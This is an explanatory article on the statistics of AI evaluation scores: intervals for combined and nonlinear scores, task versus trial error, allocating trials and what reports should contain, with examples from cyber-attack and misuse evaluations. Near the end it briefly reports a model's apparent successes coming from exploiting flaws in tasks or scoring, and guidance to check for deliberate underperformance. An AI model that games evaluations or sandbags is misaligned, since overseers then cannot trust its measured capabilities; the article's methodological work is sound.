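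Other evidence points to a real improvement. Only the newer version completed AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower (3 of 10 attempts). If the earlier version also had ten attempts, an exact test combining the two simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the newer version as much stronger, but it refers to AISI's tests, so it is not entirely independent evidence.

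The results are much clearer about whether the model can complete the attack at all. Even if its success rate were 7%, the lower end of the earlier version's exact interval, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of at least one success. This estimate applies only to this simulation, which has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering security alerts.

One completion more or less can visibly move an interval this wide. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI later reported 3 of 10. The exact interval is 3% to 56% for 2 completions and 7% to 65% for 3.

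AISI also plots the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32 for the earlier version. The shaded band around each average extends from the worst run to the best. Extra runs can only widen this band, so it isn't a confidence interval, which usually narrows with more runs.

### Carrying one uncertain rate through the rule

In the running example, with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and a true harmonic mean of 0.18, the score rises whenever the weak rate rises, so the evaluator can put both ends of the weak rate's interval into the formula. After one success, the exact interval for the rate is 0.005 to 0.72, so the interval for the score is 0.01 to 0.80. The score's interval contains the true score exactly when the rate's interval contains the true rate, so both intervals have the same coverage.

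This also works for pass@k on a single task. One success in five trials gives an exact interval of 2.5% to 99.8% for pass@5, which covers almost the whole possible range.

The table compares this approach with three general methods: the delta method, the bootstrap and posterior draws.

| Method | 0 successes | 1 success | 2 successes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0 to 0 | −0.14 to 0.80 | 0.14 to 0.97 | 40% |
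| Ordinary bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.72 | 0 to 0.85 | 40% |
| Bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 0 to 0.58 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.88 | 92% |
| Wilson interval put through the formula | 0 to 0.59 | 0.07 to 0.74 | 0.21 to 0.83 | 92% |
| Exact interval put through the formula | 0 to 0.66 | 0.01 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.88 | 99% |
| Posterior draws, uniform prior | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.08 to 0.75 | 0.21 to 0.83 | 92% |

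### The delta method

The delta method treats the rule as a straight line near the observed rates. For two components with separate trials, it estimates the standard error of the score as

√(S_a² × a(1 − a)/n_a + S_b² × b(1 − b)/n_b)

Here a and b are the observed rates, n_a and n_b are the numbers of trials, and S_a and S_b are the score's sensitivities to each component. The interval extends 1.96 of these standard errors on either side of the plug-in score.

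After one success in the running example, the sensitivity to the weak component is 1.34 and that component's estimated standard error is 0.179. Multiplying them gives a standard error of 0.24 for the score, so the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.80, although a harmonic mean of success rates can't be negative. After no successes, the component's estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. In that case, the method gives no interval for the geometric mean, because it multiplies an infinite sensitivity by a standard error of zero.

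The delta method also fails at the corner of a minimum, where components tie for the lowest true rate. It uses the component with the lowest observed rate and ignores the possibility that its rate was lowest by chance. If ten components have the same true rate, a 95% interval contains the true minimum only about 78% of the time, even with thousands of trials per component. Each of ten independent estimates has a 2.5% chance of being more than 1.96 standard errors too low, so the chance that none of them is that low is 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. When the interval misses, it is almost always too low. More trials don't help, because they shrink the interval and the selection error at the same rate.

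### The bootstrap

A bootstrap interval is the middle 95% of the scores calculated from resampled sets of trials. It is popular for complicated scores because it needs no formula for the standard error.

A bootstrap interval has the same weakness as bootstrap bias correction, because resampling trials that all agree always gives the same score. In the running example, the interval is therefore 0 to 0 in 59% of evaluations.

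*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) proposes adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling. Five failures then become one success in seven trials, so the resampled sets vary. In the running example, this raises coverage from 40% to 92%.

Many benchmarks have several levels, such as runs within tasks, and an evaluator can resample at each level. AISI uses 1,000 resamples of both tasks and runs for its estimates of how long a cyber task a model can complete. For AI agents that operate mobile applications, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilson intervals for individual test configurations and a multi-level bootstrap for the overall score. That score is an average of success rates, so the combining rule adds no bias.

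However, if each task has its own nonlinear score, resampling tasks produces an interval around a biased average. For the harmonic mean on tasks like the running example, a 95% interval based on the variation between tasks contains the true value about 74% of the time with 100 tasks, but only about 1% of the time with 1,000.

### Posterior draws

An evaluator can also apply the rule to posterior draws, as Kher and colleagues did, and take the middle 95% of the resulting scores as a credible interval. Bowyer and colleagues use the same approach for ratios and other scores that aren't simple averages.

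Suppose the strong component's rate is also uncertain, with five successes in five trials, and the weak component has one success in five. The posterior interval for the harmonic mean is about 0.08 to 0.74, almost the same as when the strong rate is known to be 0.9.

The choice of prior has a much larger effect. After no successes, the upper end of the interval is 0.61 with a uniform prior but 0.37 with a beta(1, 9) prior, which has a mean of 0.1. Unlike the exact interval, a credible interval has no guaranteed coverage at each true rate, so a poorly chosen prior can make it misleadingly narrow.

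### Simultaneous bounds on the components

An evaluator who wants a guarantee without a prior can use simultaneous bounds, intervals that together contain all the true component rates in at least 95% of evaluations. A simple way to build them is to divide the permitted 5% error equally between the components, so that with two components, each gets a 97.5% exact interval.

If the score rises with every component, its lowest possible value comes from the lower ends of all the intervals and its highest from the upper ends. If the score falls as some component rises, the evaluator swaps the ends for that component. The swap applies to SU-HM, which combines attack success with task completion, because SU-HM falls as the attack success rate rises.

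With five successes in five trials for the strong component and one in five for the weak, the bounds are:

| Component | Successes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5 of 5 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Weak | 1 of 5 | 0.003 | 0.76 |
| Harmonic mean | | 0.005 | 0.87 |

This method's intervals are safe but very wide. If the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1, they contain the true score more than 99.9% of the time, partly because each endpoint is calculated with both components at their extremes in the same direction.

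When only an upper bound matters, the evaluator can get a tighter one by deciding in advance to assign the whole 5% error to the weak component. A success rate can't exceed 1, so the harmonic mean can't exceed 2b/(1 + b), where b is the weak component's rate. After no successes in five trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on b is 0.45, which gives an upper bound of 0.62 on the score without any trials of the strong component. Splitting the error between the components would give 0.69.

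For a minimum or maximum, separate bounds can waste even more information. Suppose a model fails all five trials on each of ten tasks. Dividing a 5% error probability equally among the tasks gives an upper bound of 65% on each task's success rate, and therefore on both the minimum and the maximum. But if the lowest true success rate is m, every task has a rate of at least m, so the probability of 50 failures is at most (1 − m)^50. Setting that equal to 5% gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the minimum. For the maximum, the upper bound is 45%, the same as for a single task.

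### Coverage evidence from the F1 score

Researchers have tested these methods most directly on the F1 score, which measures how well a classifier finds cases of interest. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the classifier flags. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

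Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, compared four intervals in simulations with a million samples per condition. Their methods use the fact that F1 depends on only one proportion, F* = TP/(TP + FP + FN), because

F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*)

This is the harmonic mean of F* and 1, so it has the same form as the running example with the strong component fixed at 1. Lam and colleagues' exact and "Wilson indirect" methods each compute an interval for F* and apply this formula to its endpoints. The Wald method is the delta method. The "Wilson direct" method applies Wilson's condition to F1, using a standard error calculated from each possible true score.

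The table gives the range of coverage over three scenarios, with true F1 scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.32.

| Method | 25 documents | 50 documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 90.3% to 92.9% | 92.5% to 94.2% | 94.1% to 94.4% |
| Exact | 97.1% to 97.6% | 96.5% to 96.9% | 96.2% to 96.4% |
| Wilson direct | 94.9% to 95.3% | 94.5% to 95.3% | 94.9% to 95.0% |
| Wilson indirect | 95.0% to 95.4% | 94.7% to 95.2% | 94.9% to 95.2% |

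Bowyer and colleagues compared intervals built from posterior draws of F1 with bootstrap intervals on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 cases. The posterior intervals' coverage was close to the stated level, while the bootstrap's was consistently too low. This test favours the Bayesian method because the true values came from the same uniform prior that the analysis assumed. When the team tried mismatched priors for single success rates, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide with few cases, and their coverage generally stayed at least as good as the normal approximation's.

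Anglin's study, published in June 2026, is closer to the conditions of a dangerous-capability evaluation because the cases of interest are rare. Only 10% of the simulated texts were positive, so a sample of 30 to 100 texts contained 3 to 10 positives on average. True precision and recall ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90% at these sample sizes, and was often below 95% with 100 to 300 texts. Adding one imaginary case to each of the four categories (true and false positives and negatives) raised coverage to about 95% or higher in almost every condition.

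### How far this carries over to safety scores

The warnings about the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap also apply to safety scores, where both methods can do much worse than in the F1 studies. In Lam and colleagues' hardest condition, the classifier finds four true positives on average, and the delta method gives a zero-width interval in only 1.3% of samples. In the running example, the average is half a success, and 59% of evaluations give a zero-width interval.

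Lam and colleagues' formulas work only for a score that reduces to a single proportion. Most safety scores combine components measured in separate trials, such as attacks stopped and tasks completed, so the formulas apply only if all but one of the components are known almost exactly. Otherwise, the evaluator needs posterior draws or simultaneous bounds.

Anglin's pseudo-counts pull precision and recall towards 0.5, and the study includes no true values below 0.5. The 92% coverage in the running example suggests the method can still work for a low success rate, but one example isn't enough to show that it works in general. The true rate could also be far below 0.1, in which case the interval would mostly reflect the pseudo-counts.

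A method that gives good coverage for one task can still give poor coverage for an average over many tasks, because averaging narrows the interval but doesn't remove the upward bias from the prior. With 100 tasks like the running example and a separate uniform prior for each weak rate, a typical 95% credible interval for the average harmonic mean would be about 0.28 to 0.35, while the true value is 0.18. A hierarchical model can reduce this error if its assumed distribution fits the tasks.

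## Planning trials and reporting the result

An average over tasks has a source of error that repeated trials can't reveal, because a different set of tasks would have given a different score. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose how many tasks to use as well as how many trials to run on each.

### Task error and trial error

Suppose the evaluator runs n trials on each of M tasks and averages the observed success rates. The variance of that average, which is the square of its standard error, is

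(B + W/n)/M

B is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single trial. More tasks reduce the contributions of both B and W, but more trials per task reduce only the contribution of W.

In a simulated evaluation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu estimated a standard error of 0.073. Ignoring this structure and treating all 400 runs as independent gave 0.025, because that calculation counts every repeat as a new task.

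If the evaluator cares only about these particular tasks, the variance is W/(nM), but B remains in the variance if the tasks represent a wider class of threats. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For the typical model, an interval that pooled all 495 runs was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the original 99.

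Even repeating each problem indefinitely would have narrowed the typical interval for new problems by only 14%, because about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small coding model. In eight runs of 128 tasks, the model never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10. The variation within tasks was only 34% of what the binomial formula gives when every run has the same chance of success.

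Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the trade-off directly. They compared two search strategies for question-answering agents under three designs that each used about 34 million tokens:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

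### When extra trials are worth more than extra tasks

These results favour more tasks, but they assume that a new task costs little to create. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of trials per task when it doesn't:

n = √((W/B) × (cost of a task/cost of a trial))

With their data, the best number of runs per task is about 0.53 times the square root of the ratio of task cost to run cost, so a task that costs 100 times as much as a run justifies about five runs. Realistic attack simulations take a lot of work to build, so repeated runs are more worthwhile for them than for coding puzzles.

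Applying a nonlinear rule within each task is another reason to run more trials. In the example below, the weak component has a success rate of 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks in the population and 0.8 on the rest, and the strong component has a known rate of 0.9. The table shows four ways to allocate 500 trials of the weak component, with the root mean squared error in the last column.

| Tasks × trials | Plain mean of the weak rate: standard error | Mean of the harmonic means: bias | Standard error | Typical error |
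|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 0.021 | −0.126 | 0.020 | 0.127 |
| 100 × 5 | 0.032 | −0.031 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 50 × 10 | 0.041 | −0.016 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| 25 × 20 | 0.055 | −0.008 | 0.050 | 0.051 |

One trial per task is best for the plain mean but by far the worst of the four designs for the harmonic mean, where five to ten trials per task work well.

As the budget grows, both the number of tasks and the number of trials per task should increase. For a smooth rule, the number of tasks should increase faster. For a rule with a corner, such as a minimum, the general error bound of Rainforth and colleagues is tightest when the two increase in equal proportion.

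### Related tasks count for less

The variance formula assumes that tasks are independent draws from the population. But many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several flaws in one program. A model that succeeds on one task in a group is more likely to succeed on the others.

If each group has m tasks and any two scores in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent tasks by a factor called the design effect:

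design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective number of independent observations. For example, 100 tasks in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.74 within each group, carry about as much information as 13 independent tasks. The same formula applies to repeated runs of one task, with the task treated as the group.

Few evaluation reports gave error bars when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended clustered standard errors, a correction from the social sciences that estimates the correlation within groups of questions from the results. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

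The correction needs many groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) asked whether evaluators can instead predict the effect of grouping from earlier data. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by varying templates. The standard error of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

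Pilot results from 15 other questions predicted this increase well. The median predicted ratio was 3.49 and the median measured ratio was 3.52, although individual predictions were off by up to 16%. The calculation had to account for the limited pool of templates, because the simple design-effect formula predicted only 2.77.

Grouping matters less when the groups are more varied. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 software tasks from two code repositories were about as informative as 26 tasks drawn at random.

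Qiu also used the pilot data to widen ordinary 95% intervals. With ten templates, this raised coverage for pass@1, the plain success rate, from 54% to 93%. For pass@16, the widened intervals covered the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. One likely reason is that the pilot was too small to measure how pass@16 varied between templates. The estimated correlation ranged from 0 to 0.61 across repeated splits of the data. A pilot of 24 questions raised coverage to 88% and 82%, still too low. Qiu advises evaluators to label such intervals as uncalibrated.

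No correction works if every task comes from one source and there is no outside data. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in V8, so its results alone can't show how much a model's score would change on other software.

### Comparing two models

Comparisons are more precise when both models attempt the same tasks. The variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B here stand for the two models' average scores. The covariance is positive if the models tend to find the same tasks hard, so pairing the results task by task removes much of the task error. Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever they are practicable. If the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

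Pairing removes task error but not trial error, so repeating trials helps more when comparing models than when scoring a single model. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both kinds of error for many pairs of models and found that trial error was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect a gap of about 11 points between typical models. Pairing the results and averaging over many answers reduces the detectable gap to 2 to 4 points.

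The number of runs needed rises steeply as the difference to be detected shrinks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-Bench-Verified takes about nine runs of the benchmark per agent, and that detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% significance level.

### Simulating the evaluation first

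Formulas become awkward when an evaluation combines several components, zeros and a curved rule. A simulation is easier and takes a few lines of code:

1. Choose plausible true success rates for every component, including low and high cases, and calculate the true score.
2. Draw random successes and failures with the planned numbers of tasks and trials.
3. Compute the score and its interval exactly as the final report will, including the treatment of zeros.
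4. Repeat about 10,000 times, then read off the bias, the standard error and the coverage of the interval.

Suppose the plan is to test 20 similar tasks, with five trials of each component, and to average the harmonic means. The strong component's rate is 0.9, and the evaluator is unsure about the weak one. A long simulation would give these results:

| Weak rate | True score | Average score | Bias | Standard error |
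|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.032 | −0.007 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.153 | −0.027 | 0.044 |
| 0.3 | 0.450 | 0.408 | −0.042 | 0.053 |

With 20 tasks, the standard error is larger than the bias in every row. With 100 tasks, the standard errors would fall by more than half and the biases would stay the same, so the bias would be larger than the standard error in the last two rows. In those two cases, the evaluator would do better to run more trials per task than to add more tasks.

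The table also shows that comparing two models doesn't cancel the bias. If one model has a weak rate of 0.02 and the other 0.3, the true gap between their scores is 0.411, but the measured gap averages 0.376.

A simulation reflects only the errors the evaluator builds into it. If the trials depend on one another or the tasks differ more than assumed, the real standard error will be larger than the simulated one.

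### Putting trials where the score is sensitive

An evaluator can often improve a score without spending more by moving trials from one component to another. The number of trials for each component should be proportional to

sensitivity × √(p(1 − p)) / √(cost per trial)

This extends a classic result called Neyman allocation, which gives more trials to tasks with more variable results.

In the running example, the rates of 0.9 and 0.1 have equal standard deviations, and the harmonic mean is 81 times as sensitive to the weak one. If trials cost the same, the formula therefore gives 81 trials of the weak component for each trial of the strong one. If a trial of the weak component costs 100 times as much, the ratio falls to about 8 to 1.

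The formula relies on the straight-line approximation behind the delta method, which fails when a component has only one or two trials. The exact results for a budget of 20 equally expensive trials show how far to follow it:

| Strong trials | Weak trials | Bias | Standard error | Chance of a zero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −0.014 | 0.146 | 35% |
| 5 | 15 | −0.010 | 0.121 | 21% |
| 2 | 18 | −0.011 | 0.112 | 16% |
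| 1 | 19 | −0.023 | 0.118 | 22% |

Moving from an even split of 20 trials to 5 for the strong component and 15 for the weaker one cuts the standard error by 17%. An even split would need about 29 trials to match that. The most extreme split is worse than the next most extreme, because a single failed trial of the strong component makes the whole score zero. The split of 5 and 15 is a sensible choice because it gets most of the reduction in standard error and still checks that the strong component is strong.

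The evaluator doesn't know the true rates in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running a few pilot trials of each question, estimating how variable the results are, and dividing the remaining trials accordingly. Very small pilots can cause this method to badly misallocate trials. There is a 73% chance that three pilot trials of the weak component will all fail. If they do, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns no more trials to the component that needs them most.

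Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each pilot, for planning only, avoids this. If the weak component fails all three pilot trials and the strong one passes all three, the planning rates are 0.2 and 0.8, and the recommended ratio is 16 to 1.

Pooling the pilot with the later trials can also bias the observed rate, because the pilot's results affect how many trials follow. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes how to avoid this by estimating the rate separately from each stage and averaging the two estimates with weights chosen before the evaluation. Each success rate estimated this way is unbiased, but a nonlinear score calculated from those rates will still be biased.

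If the evaluation informs several decisions, the distance to each threshold also matters. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes a design that shifts the budget towards whichever comparison is closest to its threshold, where extra data is most likely to change the decision.

### What a report should contain

Readers who have the counts behind a score can recalculate it or calculate a different one. The table lists what they need, with an invented two-stage attack as an example.

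| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Successes and trials for each component | Stage 1: 5 of 5. Stage 2: 1 of 5. |
| The exact rule and its treatment of zeros | Harmonic mean of the observed rates: 0.33. No successes at either stage would give 0. |
| An interval and its method | 0.005 to 0.87, from exact 97.5% intervals for both stages |
| The bound that matters for the decision | One-sided 95% upper bound: 0.79 |
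| How the evaluator selected the attacks | Best of four in earlier trials; the counts above come from new trials |
| The score under a second rule | Product of the two rates: 0.20 |

A report on many tasks should also state how many groups they come from and whether the interval covers only these tasks or the wider population of tasks.

Labelling the interval matters because readers easily misread error bars. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that AI companies often plot one standard error either side of the score. Such a bar has about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals and criticises an Anthropic chart that explains how the company computed its error bars but not what they represent.

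The second rule shows how much a conclusion depends on the evaluator's choices. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, ranks models by the share of tasks they pass in all three trials, with a pass mark of 0.75. When the ranking was recalculated with other pass marks, its rank correlation with the original was at least 0.89 for marks from 0.70 to 0.80, but fell to 0.74 for a mark of 0.90. Readers can therefore trust the broad order more than the exact positions.

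### How this compares with OpenAI's guidance

The guidance on third-party evaluations that OpenAI published in May 2026 asks for a different set of details:

- the claim that the evaluation is meant to support
- the content of the tasks
- the system tested, including its tools and safeguards
- the budget, including attempts, tokens, time and cost
- the methods used to draw out the model's best performance
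- checks for problems such as leaked answers, refusals and deliberate underperformance.

Both lists include the number of attempts, but OpenAI's omits successes per component, the combining rule and an interval, so an evaluator could follow it completely and still publish a harmonic mean that nobody else can check.

OpenAI's list, however, also covers errors that no interval reflects. In METR's tests, GPT-5.4 at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring. OpenAI also advises evaluators to describe a result as a lower bound if performance is still improving at the largest budget they tried. A narrow interval around such a result would show only how precisely they measured performance at that budget.

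*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, raises the related concern that reporting results only with a model's safeguards on may make the model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them.

### A profile or a single score

Some researchers would rather not combine the components at all. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and published a profile for each, with three entries:

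- **Knowledge:** an ability estimate from multiple-choice questions.
- **Defence:** a score from 0 to 100 for how well the model resists five rounds of escalating pressure.
- **Harm:** the share of harmful queries that produce no compliant answer, paired with the severity of the answers when the model does comply.

They argue that adding these entries would be meaningless because their units differ, and that a combined figure hides important differences. Their clearest example uses expected harm, the share of queries a model answers multiplied by the average severity of its answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every query, with an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 10.5% unanswered, but its answers had an average severity of 77.1. The two models' expected harm is almost the same, 69.6 and 69.0, but the first model needs better refusals and the second also needs less dangerous answers.

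The profile also helps show where the protection comes from. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest expected harm of the 12 models, at 58.3, if empty replies count as safe, but its figure rises to 73.0 if only explicit refusals do. Jin and colleagues attribute the empty replies to filters outside the model, which the provider could change.

The case for a single rule is that a developer must either release a model or hold it back, and a profile alone doesn't determine which. Any consistent way of deciding amounts to a rule for combining the profile's entries. If the developer doesn't publish that rule, outsiders can't check it, and the developer can look at the results and then emphasise whichever entry looks best.

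Instead of using a sum, the rule could require extra safeguards if knowledge is above one threshold and defence is below another, which avoids adding scores in different units. But this is an all-tasks threshold rule, so it has the same errors as other such rules when there are few data. The thresholds would also depend on the grader. On a sample of defence transcripts, the AI judge scored models 23.8 points higher on average than three human experts did, so Jin and colleagues use its scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

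A single number need not be biased either. Expected harm is the average severity over all queries, with unanswered queries counted as zero, so multiplying the fraction of queries answered by the average severity among them adds no bias.

An evaluator has good reason to fix a rule before testing, because a decision has to be made, and also to publish the component counts, because of the objections to a summed score. A reader who disagrees with the rule can then apply another one to the same counts.
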